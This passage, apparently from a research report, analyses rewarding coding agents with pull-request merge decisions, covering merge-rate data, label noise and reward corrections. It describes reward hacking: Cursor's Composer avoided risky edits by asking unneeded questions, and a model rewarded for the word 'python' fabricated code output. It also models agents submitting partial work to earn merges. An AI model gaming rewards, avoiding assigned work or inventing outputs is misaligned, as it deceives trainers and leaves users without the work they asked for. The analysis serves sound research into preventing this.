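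Google's work on repairing bugs mostly reports whether patches are plausible, meaning that they pass tests. According to Maddila and colleagues, Google had tested its repair agent, Passerine, only on past bugs and had not yet put it into production, so its results don't measure how often patches land.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2025) used Passerine to study how to avoid showing developers bad patches. It added one filter before the repair and one after. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt the bug. After the agent finishes, the system checks that the code builds and passes existing tests. A language model then describes what a correct fix should do and, in a second call, judges the patch against that description.

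The filters were tested on 174 bugs that people had reported. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test the agent hadn't seen.

| Filtering | Bugs left | Success rate for one patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Prediction from the bug report | 39 | 21% |
| Prediction, then the model's yes-or-no verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Prediction, then the top quarter of patches by confidence | 25 | 35% |
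| Prediction, then the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

The agent is equally good in every row, as in the earlier example where operators discard bad patches before opening a pull request. If developers saw one patch per bug, the unfiltered system would show them about 20 good patches and up to 154 bad ones. With the strictest filter, they would see about six of each. Developers would waste far less time but miss about 14 good patches, which suits a company that mainly wants to protect its reviewers.

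Cambronero and colleagues also examined 50 bugs that automatic tools had found, including memory errors and data races, where parts of a program interfere with one another. Only about half of the patches that passed a test reproducing the bug were equivalent to the real fix. The researchers suggest that some patches for data races added a lock that fixed the bug but blocked other parts of the program for too long.

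Another 198 bugs came from a live deployment, in which the agent repaired crashes caused by missing values. The strictest filter raised the acceptance rate from 38% to 62%. Patches that code owners accepted went into Google's code, but 62% isn't a landing rate because it also includes patches that no owner had seen and that the researchers judged themselves. Cambronero and colleagues don't report how many patches landed.

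| System | Numerator | Denominator | Who approves | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Agent | 405 landed diffs | 1,589 published diffs | Engineers, usually from the team that owns the test | 25.5% |
| Engineering Agent | 405 landed diffs | 1,285 reviewed diffs | The same engineers | 31.5% |
| WhatsCode, Intents | 708 diffs landed without edits | About 2,280 published diffs that nobody edited | Code owners across the organization | 31% |
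| WhatsCode, PowerShell | 252 diffs landed without edits | 304 diffs that nobody edited, leaving out duplicates | A dedicated team | 83% |
| WhatsCode, PowerShell | 564 diffs landed with or without edits | 632 generated diffs | A dedicated team | 89% |
| RACER | Landed diffs with no human changes | All landed diffs that RACER initiated | Engineers | 35% |
| RADAR | 331,720 diffs landed automatically | 535,290 diffs that RADAR reviewed | Fixed rules and models | 62% |
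| Google ID migration | 443 landed changes that the model wrote or started | 595 landed changes | A developer, then code owners | 74% |
| Google patch filtering, human-reported bugs | Patches that pass a hidden test | Patches left after the strictest filter, for 12 bugs | Nobody; a test decides | 53% |
| Google patch filtering, missing-value crashes | Patches judged acceptable | Patches left after the strictest filter | Code owners or the researchers | 62% |

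## Does rewarding merges push agents toward small and easy changes?

A merge reward can push an agent toward small and easy changes if the agent has some control over what it submits. A merged one-line fix and a merged redesign that took weeks both get a label of 1, and projects are more likely to merge the one-line fix. At WhatsApp, an agent's landing rate varied widely with the kind of warning it was fixing. There is fairly good evidence that size and task type affect acceptance, but the evidence that training on acceptance changes what a model attempts comes from products that don't use merges.

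### Do projects merge small changes more often?

*Small Patches Get In!* (Weißgerber, Neu and Diehl, 2008) studied patches emailed to two open-source projects, the audio compressor FLAC and the network file system OpenAFS. Each project accepted about 40% of its patches overall, but a much smaller share of the large ones. In FLAC, patches of more than 15 lines made up 16% of submissions and only 3.6% of acceptances, so the project accepted about 9% of them. That figure is based on only three accepted patches. In OpenAFS, patches of 25 lines or more made up 18% of submissions and 11% of acceptances, so the project accepted about 24% of them.

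The counting rule also made large patches less likely to count as accepted. Weißgerber and colleagues counted a patch as accepted only if all its lines went into the code in a single revision. Suppose a maintainer has a 5% chance of rewriting any given line before accepting it. A two-line patch has a 90% chance of going in unchanged, and a 20-line patch has a 36% chance, even if the maintainer likes both equally.

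Phannachitta, Jirapiwong and colleagues objected to this rule in *An Analysis of Gradual Patch Application*. They measured the share of each patch's lines that were accepted, whether at once or over several commits, and found that small patches had no advantage by this measure in the Apache web server or the Eclipse development platform. These are different projects, though, and the share of lines accepted is closer to code survival than to a merge label. GitHub's label is all or nothing, but the author can revise the change before the decision, so rewriting one line doesn't change the label from 1 to 0.

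*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* compared agents' merged and unmerged pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. The unmerged ones, which included some that were still open, tended to be slightly larger. Cliff's delta, the chance that a random unmerged pull request is larger than a random merged one minus the chance that it is smaller, was 0.17 for changed lines and 0.10 for changed files. Ignoring ties, the unmerged pull request would have more changed lines about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

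Nachuma and Zibran's regression also suggests that larger pull requests are less likely to be merged. Farrag cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues in which merge probability fell with size for every agent.

Still, a pull request's size predicts whether it is merged less well than the project it is sent to. In Qi and colleagues' data on performance fixes, projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of new fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fix made as much difference. An agent that can choose where it sends its work could therefore gain more reward by picking projects with high merge rates than by writing shorter patches.

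Maintainers rarely give size as the reason for rejecting a pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* manually classifies 562 rejected pull requests. The largest groups were 228 that nobody had meaningfully reviewed, 142 duplicates and 99 with failing builds or tests. Size has no category of its own, though one reviewer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) cites an older study of Eclipse and Mozilla that attributed only 0.3% of rejections to size. Large changes probably do worse because they have more places for a bug or an unwanted edit, and because reviewers put them off. Whatever the cause, an agent in training gets more reward for doing less.

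### Acceptance and speed

Kudrjavets and colleagues examined 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects in ten programming languages and found only a weak link between the number of changed lines and the time to merge. The rank correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that a larger change always takes longer, and it ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across languages. This finding is sometimes read as showing that size doesn't matter.

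Every pull request in that dataset was merged, so it can't show whether large changes are refused more often. Weißgerber and colleagues found that size affected whether a patch was accepted but had no significant effect on how long acceptance took.

A fast merge doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's pull request is small. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined whether agents update the documentation when they change code. Pull requests that updated it were 3.9 times as large as those that didn't, yet they merged faster, in a median of 40 seconds. Any real review of pull requests merged that quickly must have happened before they were opened.

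A merge label ignores speed in any case, unless the trainer sets a deadline.

### Easy kinds of task

Merge rates differ more clearly by task type than by size. The table gives merge rates in AIDev from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The second study included only closed pull requests with a review or comment from someone other than their creator.

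| Task | All agent pull requests | Closed, with outside feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 82.1% |
| CI configuration | 79% | 75.0% |
| Build configuration | 74% | 72.5% |
| New features | About 71% | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 66.0% |
| Performance | 55% | 55.4% |

The feature rate in the first column is calculated from that study's rates for each agent. The two columns aren't independent, because they draw on the same collection. But the second leaves out nearly four fifths of the pull requests, including most of the instant self-merges, and the order is almost the same. Documentation's advantage therefore isn't due only to operators approving their own work.

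It could still come from lenient review. Pinna and colleagues point out that maintainers may hold documentation to a lower standard. An agent rewarded for merges would gain from choosing documentation either way, but if the standard is lower, a merged documentation change is also weaker evidence of good work.

### Three selections

A task ends in a merge only if someone gives it to an agent, the result becomes a pull request, and a project accepts it. Easy tasks can have an advantage at each step, but a merge rate measures only acceptance.

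Suppose an agent's operators give it 100 documentation tasks and 100 feature requests. They open pull requests for 95 of the documentation changes, and 76 are merged. They discard most of the feature attempts and open only 40 pull requests, of which 30 are merged. The merge rates are 80% and 75%, which makes features look almost as easy as documentation. But 76% of all the documentation tasks ended in a merge, compared with 30% of the feature requests. These numbers are invented, but Codex's operators normally screened its work privately in this way in 2025.

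The first selection can make a worse agent look better. In another invented example, agent A gets mostly documentation work and agent B gets mostly feature work.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation merged | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Features merged | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Everything merged | 74 of 100 (74%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

B's merge rate is ten points higher than A's on both kinds of work but eight points lower overall, so a trainer choosing between two versions of a model by overall merge rate would keep A.

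Real data contain milder cases. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, projects accepted 77.9% of Codex's changes overall and 61.6% of Devin's, but only 59.6% of Codex's test changes and 64.7% of Devin's. The difference on tests wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The mix of tasks doesn't explain the large gaps between agents in AIDev. If Copilot and Devin had received the same mix as Codex and kept their own merge rates for each task type, their overall merge rates would have been about 43% and 54%, the same as their actual rates, calculated from the rates in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*. Differences in difficulty within each task type may still matter, because the types are broad. A bug fix can mean correcting a typo or fixing a race condition.

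### How the incentive works

Suppose an issue asks for a feature with three parts. The agent can write all three or only one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Full change | Partial change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is good | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a merge if it is good | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Chance of a merge if it is bad | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Expected reward | 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37 | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75 |
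| Value of a good change | 3 | 1 |
| Expected value | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The partial change earns twice the reward of the full change, even though it has less than half the expected value. The last row may overstate the full change's value, because a good change is of little use to the project if nobody merges it. If we count only good changes that are merged, the full change is still worth more, but by a smaller margin, at 3 × 0.33 = 0.99 compared with 0.68 for the partial one.

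The example assumes that maintainers accept partial work, but they often reject it. All seven of the incomplete pull requests that Nachuma and Zibran read had been rejected, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found 15 rejected for being incomplete. A merge rate as high as 0.85 is plausible only if the partial change works by itself or nobody notices what is missing. If projects merged fewer than 37% of partial changes, the agent would do better to complete the whole task.

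An agent can exploit the difference only if it controls the scope. An instruction such as "improve the error handling" gives it that control, because the agent could stop after one file and still have done what it was asked. An agent that finds its own tasks, as Meta's RACER does, has even more control. It could work only on unused functions and never touch the module that causes most of the bugs.

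The control disappears if the task has a fixed end point, such as a set of tests that covers all three parts. A shorter patch that passes those tests is probably just a neater solution.

Comparing attempts at the same issue, as GRPO does, removes the benefit of easy issues and lenient projects, but training can still favor partial work if the attempts differ in scope. If half the attempts at the three-part feature are full and half are partial, the average reward is 0.56. Partial attempts score 0.19 above that average and full ones 0.19 below it, so training makes partial attempts more common. Preventing this requires a fixed scope in addition to the comparison.

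Using merges to filter training data carries much less of this risk than using them as a reward. In AIDev, documentation made up about 12% of the pull requests that agents submitted and 14% of those merged. The share of bug fixes fell from 24% to 22%, and that of features stayed at 43%. A model that imitated only the merged changes would therefore see nearly the same mix of tasks as one that imitated all of them. Reinforcement learning can shift a model much further toward easy work, because each small shift earns more reward and leads to another.

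### What happened at Cursor

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on merge decisions and then tracked how much work it attempted. The nearest evidence comes from Cursor, which trains models on how users respond in its editor. This evidence is only analogous, because accepting an edit is a quicker and more private decision than merging a pull request.

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model depended on the edits it made. According to Jackson and colleagues (discussed in AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge*, 2026), Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many questions. Without a change, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. The team noticed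 the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to avoid hard work when the reward depends on acceptance, but not that it would learn to write smaller changes, because Composer avoided the edit altogether. The equivalent for a pull request agent would be to ask the operator for more details whenever an issue looks difficult. If the trainer drops tasks that never produce a pull request, the agent isn't penalized for asking.

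Cursor has also trained a model to hold back on purpose. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

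0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model gains by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model seems to have cut mostly suggestions that users would have rejected.

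Withholding a suggestion does little harm in Tab, because the programmer keeps typing. Holding back does more harm when somebody has delegated a whole task. Under the same reward, the full change in the earlier example would earn 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12 and the partial one 0.50. If the trainer raised the threshold to 50% to protect reviewers' time, the full change would earn −0.13, and an agent that could choose to do nothing would never attempt it.

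### When small is better

Some of this pressure would be welcome, because small changes are easier to review and revert. Maintainers have asked for them for decades. Google's guidance, as reported by Kudrjavets and colleagues, is that 100 lines is a reasonable size and 1,000 is too large, and Linux kernel contributors are expected to put each logical change in its own patch. Rewarding merges could usefully teach an agent to leave out unrelated edits and to shrink a bloated change before submitting it.

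Splitting the three-part feature into small changes can produce more good merged work than one large change if the agent submits all three parts. Suppose each part is useful by itself and has the same chances as the partial change above. The expected value of good merged work from all three is then 3 × 0.68 = 2.04, about twice that of the single large change. The harm comes from stopping after the first part, and a trainer can't determine whether the agent stopped from the number of lines in one pull request.

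Work that an agent leaves out may stay undone. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that 63.2% of agents' pull requests changed code without updating any documentation. When an agent changed a file without documenting the change, somebody documented a later change to that file within 90 days 24% of the time, compared with 48% when the first change came with documentation. Maintainers of some projects care more about documentation, which could explain much of that difference.

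The undocumented files also needed later fixes about 9% to 12% more often, once the researchers adjusted for the size of the changes. Without that adjustment, the documented files needed more fixes, because their pull requests were much larger. A trainer who penalized later fixes without adjusting for size would therefore penalize the more thorough work, adding to the pressure toward small changes.

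### Changing the reward

The table applies three remedies to the invented example.

| Reward | Full change | Partial change |
|---|---|---|
| Merge label alone | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Label multiplied by value (3 or 1) | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Label minus the task's average, with half the attempts of each kind | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Label, but 0 if a check finds the work incomplete (it catches 80% of partial changes) | 0.37 | 0.15 |

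Value weights work here because the full change is worth three times as much as the partial one. They would fail if the trainer valued the full change at less than about twice the partial one, since 0.75/0.37 is 2.03. It is hard to find a weight that the agent can't inflate. Jackson and colleagues say that Tab's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which is reasonable for a few lines of code in an editor. Rewarding a pull request agent for longer changes would encourage it to pad them, and a good cleanup often deletes more code than it adds. It would be safer to set the weight from the issue before the agent starts, perhaps by asking maintainers how much they want it solved.

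Subtracting a baseline for each kind of task corrects the comparison between agents A and B. Projects merged 82% of the two agents' documentation changes and 58% of their features. Given those averages, A's merge rate is 3.2 points lower than expected for its tasks, and B's is 3.2 points higher. The trainer should take the task type from the original request, because an agent that writes its own title could present an easy change as a hard one. But a baseline doesn't stop an agent from doing only part of the job, as the third row shows.

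A completeness check addresses that directly. It could be a list of requirements that a reviewer or a model compares with the change, or tests for each part of the request. In the example, the full change earns more reward once the check catches just over half of the partial changes, assuming it never fails a complete one. A crude check would do harm. If the agent had to update the documentation with every code change, it would learn to add pointless sentences, and many changes need no documentation. In De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's data, 77.5% of refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does, came without documentation.

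If the check compared each pull request with the whole issue, it would also penalize an agent that sensibly split a feature into three pull requests. The trainer could instead wait until the project has decided on all three and score the task once, by how much of the requested work was merged. A task that never produced a pull request would score 0. The agent would gain nothing by asking needless questions or giving up on the hard parts, but rewards would be fewer and arrive later.

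## What do errors in merge labels do to training?

A merge is an imperfect test for good code, because maintainers turn down some good patches and merge some bad ones. Two rates describe the errors:

- *T*, the true positive rate, is the share of good patches that maintainers merge.
- *F*, the false positive rate, is the share of bad patches that they merge.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with unreliable checkers and concludes that the pattern of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But if maintainers favor some feature of a patch whether or not the code is good, the agent can learn to produce that feature. "Good" here can mean whatever the trainer wants more of, such as code that works and suits the project.

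### Errors that depend only on quality

Suppose that nothing except quality affects the chance of a merge. A good patch then earns an average reward of *T* and a bad one earns *F*, so the gap between them is

*J* = *T* − *F*.

Perfect labels would give a gap of 1. With illustrative values of *T* = 0.68 and *F* = 0.20, the gap is 0.48. The 0.68 comes from METR's second reviews of old human patches, and the 0.20 is an assumption.

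A smaller gap means the trainer needs more labels. Suppose one version of an agent writes good patches ten percentage points more often than another. Their merge rates will differ by only 4.8 points, while the random variation in each rate stays about the same as with perfect labels. That variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the difference equally reliably takes 1/0.48², or about 4.3, times as many labels. By that ratio, the .NET team's 788 or so decisions on Copilot's work would detect a difference about as reliably as 180 perfect labels.

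If *T* and *F* are equal, *J* is 0 and no number of labels will help. This happens in a project that merges everything, where both rates are 1. If maintainers merge bad patches more often than good ones, perhaps because they approve quick hacks and put off careful rewrites, *J* is negative and training on the labels would make the agent worse.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by flipping a code checker's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts at chosen rates. They used these verdicts to train a small Qwen model with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

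| *T* | *F* | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues argue that when *J* is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. In their theory, the number of training steps grows with 1/*J*, so a *J* of 0.48 would roughly double it. That is less than the factor of 4.3 above because the theory uses averages and ignores the noise from having few labels. Their experiment stopped after two passes through the data, when the runs with noisy labels were still behind, so it doesn't show whether those runs would have caught up.

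The two rows with *J* = 0.3 resemble a strict maintainer and a lenient one. The strict checker rejected 70% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and the model learned more from it. This is partly because GRPO divides rewards by their spread. When most attempts fail, rewards from a strict checker vary little, so each success counts for more. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the strict checker's signal was about 2.3 times as strong as the lenient checker's at the start of training.

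Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses with a larger Qwen model and simple Python problems. When they reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at a problem 20% of the time, the average test score fell by less than one percentage point, although the uncertainty range includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing all attempts at a problem together lowered it to 0.891. Errors in merge labels are more like the individual reversals, because maintainers decide on each pull request separately.

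### Errors that stay in the data

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem was repeated in training, so the errors partly averaged out. But a wrong merge label in a stored dataset stays wrong on every pass.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors of this kind by replacing reference answers to math problems with wrong answers the model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. They also checked 600 training examples for a task in which models turn questions into database queries, found mistakes in 62% of them, and corrected those mistakes. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

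Other researchers have found that training can tolerate more errors. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models trained with up to 30% wrong reference answers mostly performed about as well as those trained with clean ones. Qwen models tolerated 70% on math and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. There is therefore no general error rate below which a trainer can ignore wrong labels.

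Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in an earlier dataset were correct. This mislabeling had made training on wrong answers look less harmful than it was. A study that treats closed pull requests as bad code could make the same mistake, because projects had merged some of those pull requests.

### Errors that depend on a feature

Now suppose that maintainers also prefer small patches, whatever their quality. Let *c* be 1 for a good patch and 0 for a bad one, let *s* be 1 for a small patch and 0 for a large one, and let *b* be the extra chance of a merge for being small:

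P(merge) = *F* + *Jc* + *bs*.

The agent's average reward is then *F* + *J*·P(good) + *b*·P(small). Training follows the gradient of this average, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest:

∇(average reward) = *J*∇P(good) + *b*∇P(small).

*F* disappears because it is the same for every patch. The last term rewards patches for being small, even when that doesn't improve their quality.

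With *J* = 0.48 and *b* = 0.10, making patches small raises the agent's average reward as long as it lowers their chance of being good by less than 0.10/0.48, or about 21 percentage points. If it lowers that chance by ten points, the average reward still rises by 0.10 − (0.48 × 0.10) = 0.052.

More data doesn't remove this bias. Suppose a trainer compares the two styles by merge rate, and 60% of the normal patches are good compared with 50% of the small ones. With 100 labels for each style, the trainer will pick the worse style about 77% of the time and the better one only by chance. With 10,000 labels for each, the trainer will pick the worse style practically every time.

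Author and project effects work differently, because an agent usually can't choose its operator's account or the repository. These effects mainly add noise or reward habits that happen to be common among trusted operators. They can also change *J*, which was 0.28 for trusted accounts and 0.65 for new ones in the earlier invented example.

### Can a model find the feature?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on a feature of the answer. They trained models on arithmetic problems using a checker altered to accept some wrong answers. These are the results for a small Qwen model.

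| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| A random 20% | 84.0% |
| A random 50% | 82.2% |
| Any containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When the word was "python", the model changed how it answered, writing code that nobody ran and making up the output. The harm therefore depends on what the model does to produce the rewarded feature. A model rewarded for small patches could leave out either unrelated edits or required work.

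Weaker preferences did less damage. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the model stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This is mildly reassuring because most biases in real merge decisions are a few percentage points. But the word "python" led the model away from correct answers, and a feature that is easier to combine with good work might behave differently.

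Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept wrong answers within a certain length range. This mostly just slowed training, because the range was hard for the model to hit. Wide ranges, and ranges near the model's usual length, did more harm. Maintainers' preference for small patches is probably closer to these more harmful cases, since an agent can easily write smaller patches.

Errors that reject good answers were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer correctly in Chinese. Similarly, if maintainers reject good patches that contain long comments, an agent can learn to write shorter comments and still fix the bug.

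Errors in real labels sometimes have no feature that a model can learn to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on programming tasks using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, which inflated the reward by 8.37 points in one model family. On new tasks, however, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the larger set. The wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes, and the model didn't produce more of them as training went on. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the original tests.

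### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO removes some of the bias by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose the chance of a merge also includes an amount *a* for the author and *r* for the repository:

P(merge) = *F* + *Jc* + *bs* + *a* + *r*.

All the attempts have the same *a* and *r*, so subtracting the group's average removes both. For example, suppose half of the attempts are good and all are the same size. Under a new account, good attempts earn 0.68 on average and bad ones 0.20, so the group average is 0.44. Under a trusted account, which adds 0.20, they earn 0.88 and 0.40, and the group average is 0.64. Either way, good attempts score 0.24 above the average and bad ones 0.24 below it. The size effect remains if some attempts are small and others aren't.

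Live pull requests rarely allow this comparison, since each issue normally gets one pull request and one decision. With a single attempt, the group's average is that attempt's own reward, so subtracting it leaves zero. Even if a project reviewed 16 patches for one bug, it would need only one fix, so if eight were good, at least seven good patches would be labeled 0.

A trainer can use the average for the account or repository instead, but an average of five earlier decisions is typically off by about 22 percentage points. The earlier tasks may also have been easier or harder than the current one. Paid reviews avoid these problems, as in METR's experiment, where maintainers judged about three patches per issue, but reviewers who are paid to compare patches aren't deciding what to merge.

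### Dropping unexplained closures

Maintainers give no visible reason for a third or more of the agent pull requests they close. A trainer could drop those closures to remove false negatives, but this works only if good code is more common among them than among the other closures.

Suppose a project receives 600 good patches and 400 bad ones. With *T* = 0.68 and *F* = 0.20, it closes 192 of the good patches and 320 of the bad ones. A third of all closures, about 171, have no explanation. The table shows the rates among the remaining labels.

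| Unexplained closures | *T* | *F* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the data | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Dropped, with the same mix of good and bad as other closures | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Dropped, 96 good and 75 bad | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Dropped, 19 good and 152 bad | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

If the unexplained closures are typical, dropping them barely changes *J* and wastes a sixth of the labels. But if maintainers close the worst patches without explanation, dropping those closures makes the labels less informative. It also lets an agent avoid a reward of zero by writing patches so poor that maintainers don't explain why they rejected them.

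In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team made a similar choice with users' replies to its coding assistant. The team labeled ambiguous replies neutral and left them out of the part of training that contrasts good work with bad. This avoids guessing what a user meant, but it loses some approvals, because satisfied users often move on to their next request without comment.

### Treating closures as unlabelled

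Another option is to count merged patches as good and treat closed ones as unlabelled instead of bad. Elkan and Noto (2008) proposed a method for such data, called positive-unlabelled learning. According to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020), the method assumes that every labelled example is really positive, which here means that *F* = 0. It also assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positives, so every good patch must have the same chance *T* of being merged.

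Under those assumptions,

P(good | patch) = P(merge | patch)/*T*.

The trainer fits a model that predicts merges, then estimates *T* by averaging its predictions over merged patches it hasn't seen. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that this method assumes all those merged patches are good. If *T* is 0.68, a patch with a 34% chance of being merged has a 50% chance of being good. If the project closes that patch without merging it, the chance that it's good falls to 0.5 × 0.32/0.66, or 24%, so the trainer would count it as 24% good and 76% bad.

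If *F* is really 0.20, the chance before the decision that the patch is good is only (0.34 − 0.20)/0.48, or 29%. The method would also give a certainly bad patch a 29% chance of being good, because 0.20/0.68 = 0.29.

It is also unrealistic to assume that merged patches are a random sample of good patches. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labelled examples are often the easier or more obvious ones. A small fix, for example, is easier to approve than a redesign. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) requires only that labelling is random among examples that share certain attributes. A trainer could then use a different *T* for each project and patch size, if nothing else affects which good patches get merged.

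Even when both of Elkan and Noto's assumptions hold, dividing rewards by a single *T* won't change what an agent learns from GRPO. The division scales every reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The method is more useful for estimating how much of an agent's work is good.

### Correcting for known error rates

Natarajan and colleagues (2013) showed how to correct a training loss when labels are wrong at known rates. Applied to merges, their approach replaces each label *y* with

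*y*′ = (*y* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*).

With *T* = 0.68 and *F* = 0.20, the reward for a merge becomes 1.67 and the reward for a closure becomes −0.42. Good patches then average 0.68 × 1.67 − 0.32 × 0.42 = 1, and bad ones average 0. The correction restores the full gap between them but also makes the rewards vary more, so the trainer still needs about 4.3 times as many labels.

GRPO's normalization would also cancel this change, so the methods Gupta and Joshi review apply their corrections after normalization. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 points in math and 1.5 in code from estimating the error rates and correcting for them.

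The correction fails if the rates vary in ways the trainer hasn't modelled. In the example with trusted and new accounts, pooling them equally gives *T* = 0.915 and *F* = 0.45. A bad patch from a trusted account would then receive an average reward of (0.70 − 0.45)/0.465 ≈ 0.54 instead of 0. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on errors that depended on the question. Even with the true overall error rates, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO.

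Methods that try to find wrong labels without knowing the error rates also have trouble with such errors. In simulated control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing methods had difficulty detecting errors tied to features.

### Missing labels and missing outcomes

Some patches have no merge label because the pull request is still open. To compensate, a trainer can give more weight to labels from groups where decisions are rare. Suppose an agent submits 100 easy changes and 100 hard ones, and maintainers would eventually merge 80 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. So far they have merged 72 of the 90 easy changes they have decided on, and 20 of the 50 hard ones. The raw merge rate is 92/140, or 66%. Dividing each group's merges by its share of decided cases gives (72/0.9 + 20/0.5)/200, or 60%, which is the true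 rate.

This weighting works only if the decided changes in each group are typical of that group. If maintainers decide the most promising hard changes first, the weighted estimate will still be too high. Weighting also can't recover patches that operators discarded in private or correct errors in the existing labels.

A trainer might prefer to reward what happens after the merge, such as whether anyone reverts the change. But nobody can observe that outcome for a patch that the maintainers rejected. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem. Their main example is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

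Training on merged patches can teach a model misleading lessons. Suppose maintainers merge patches without tests only after reading them with special care. Merged patches without tests might then have few bugs, and a model trained on their outcomes could learn that tests are unnecessary.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. They take the cases that a lenient judge released, remove the ones a predictive model rates riskiest, and compare the remaining failure rate with a stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. Google's readability reviews might meet this condition because the company assigns those reviewers at random, but open-source maintainers usually choose what to review. The method also evaluates only the predictive model and doesn't show whether a particular refused patch was good.

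### Checking a sample independently

Collecting more merge labels can't show which merged patches are bad. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a checker accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If their correctness were swapped, the checker would still accept both, and the training record would be the same. So no method that uses only that record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones.

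Moya and colleagues address this by auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. In their experiments, a correction based on these audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Their theory assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but maintainers sometimes reject correct patches, so a trainer using merge labels would have to audit closed patches as well.

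Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage in the milder cases, such as the one with "Certainly". Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on every second step.

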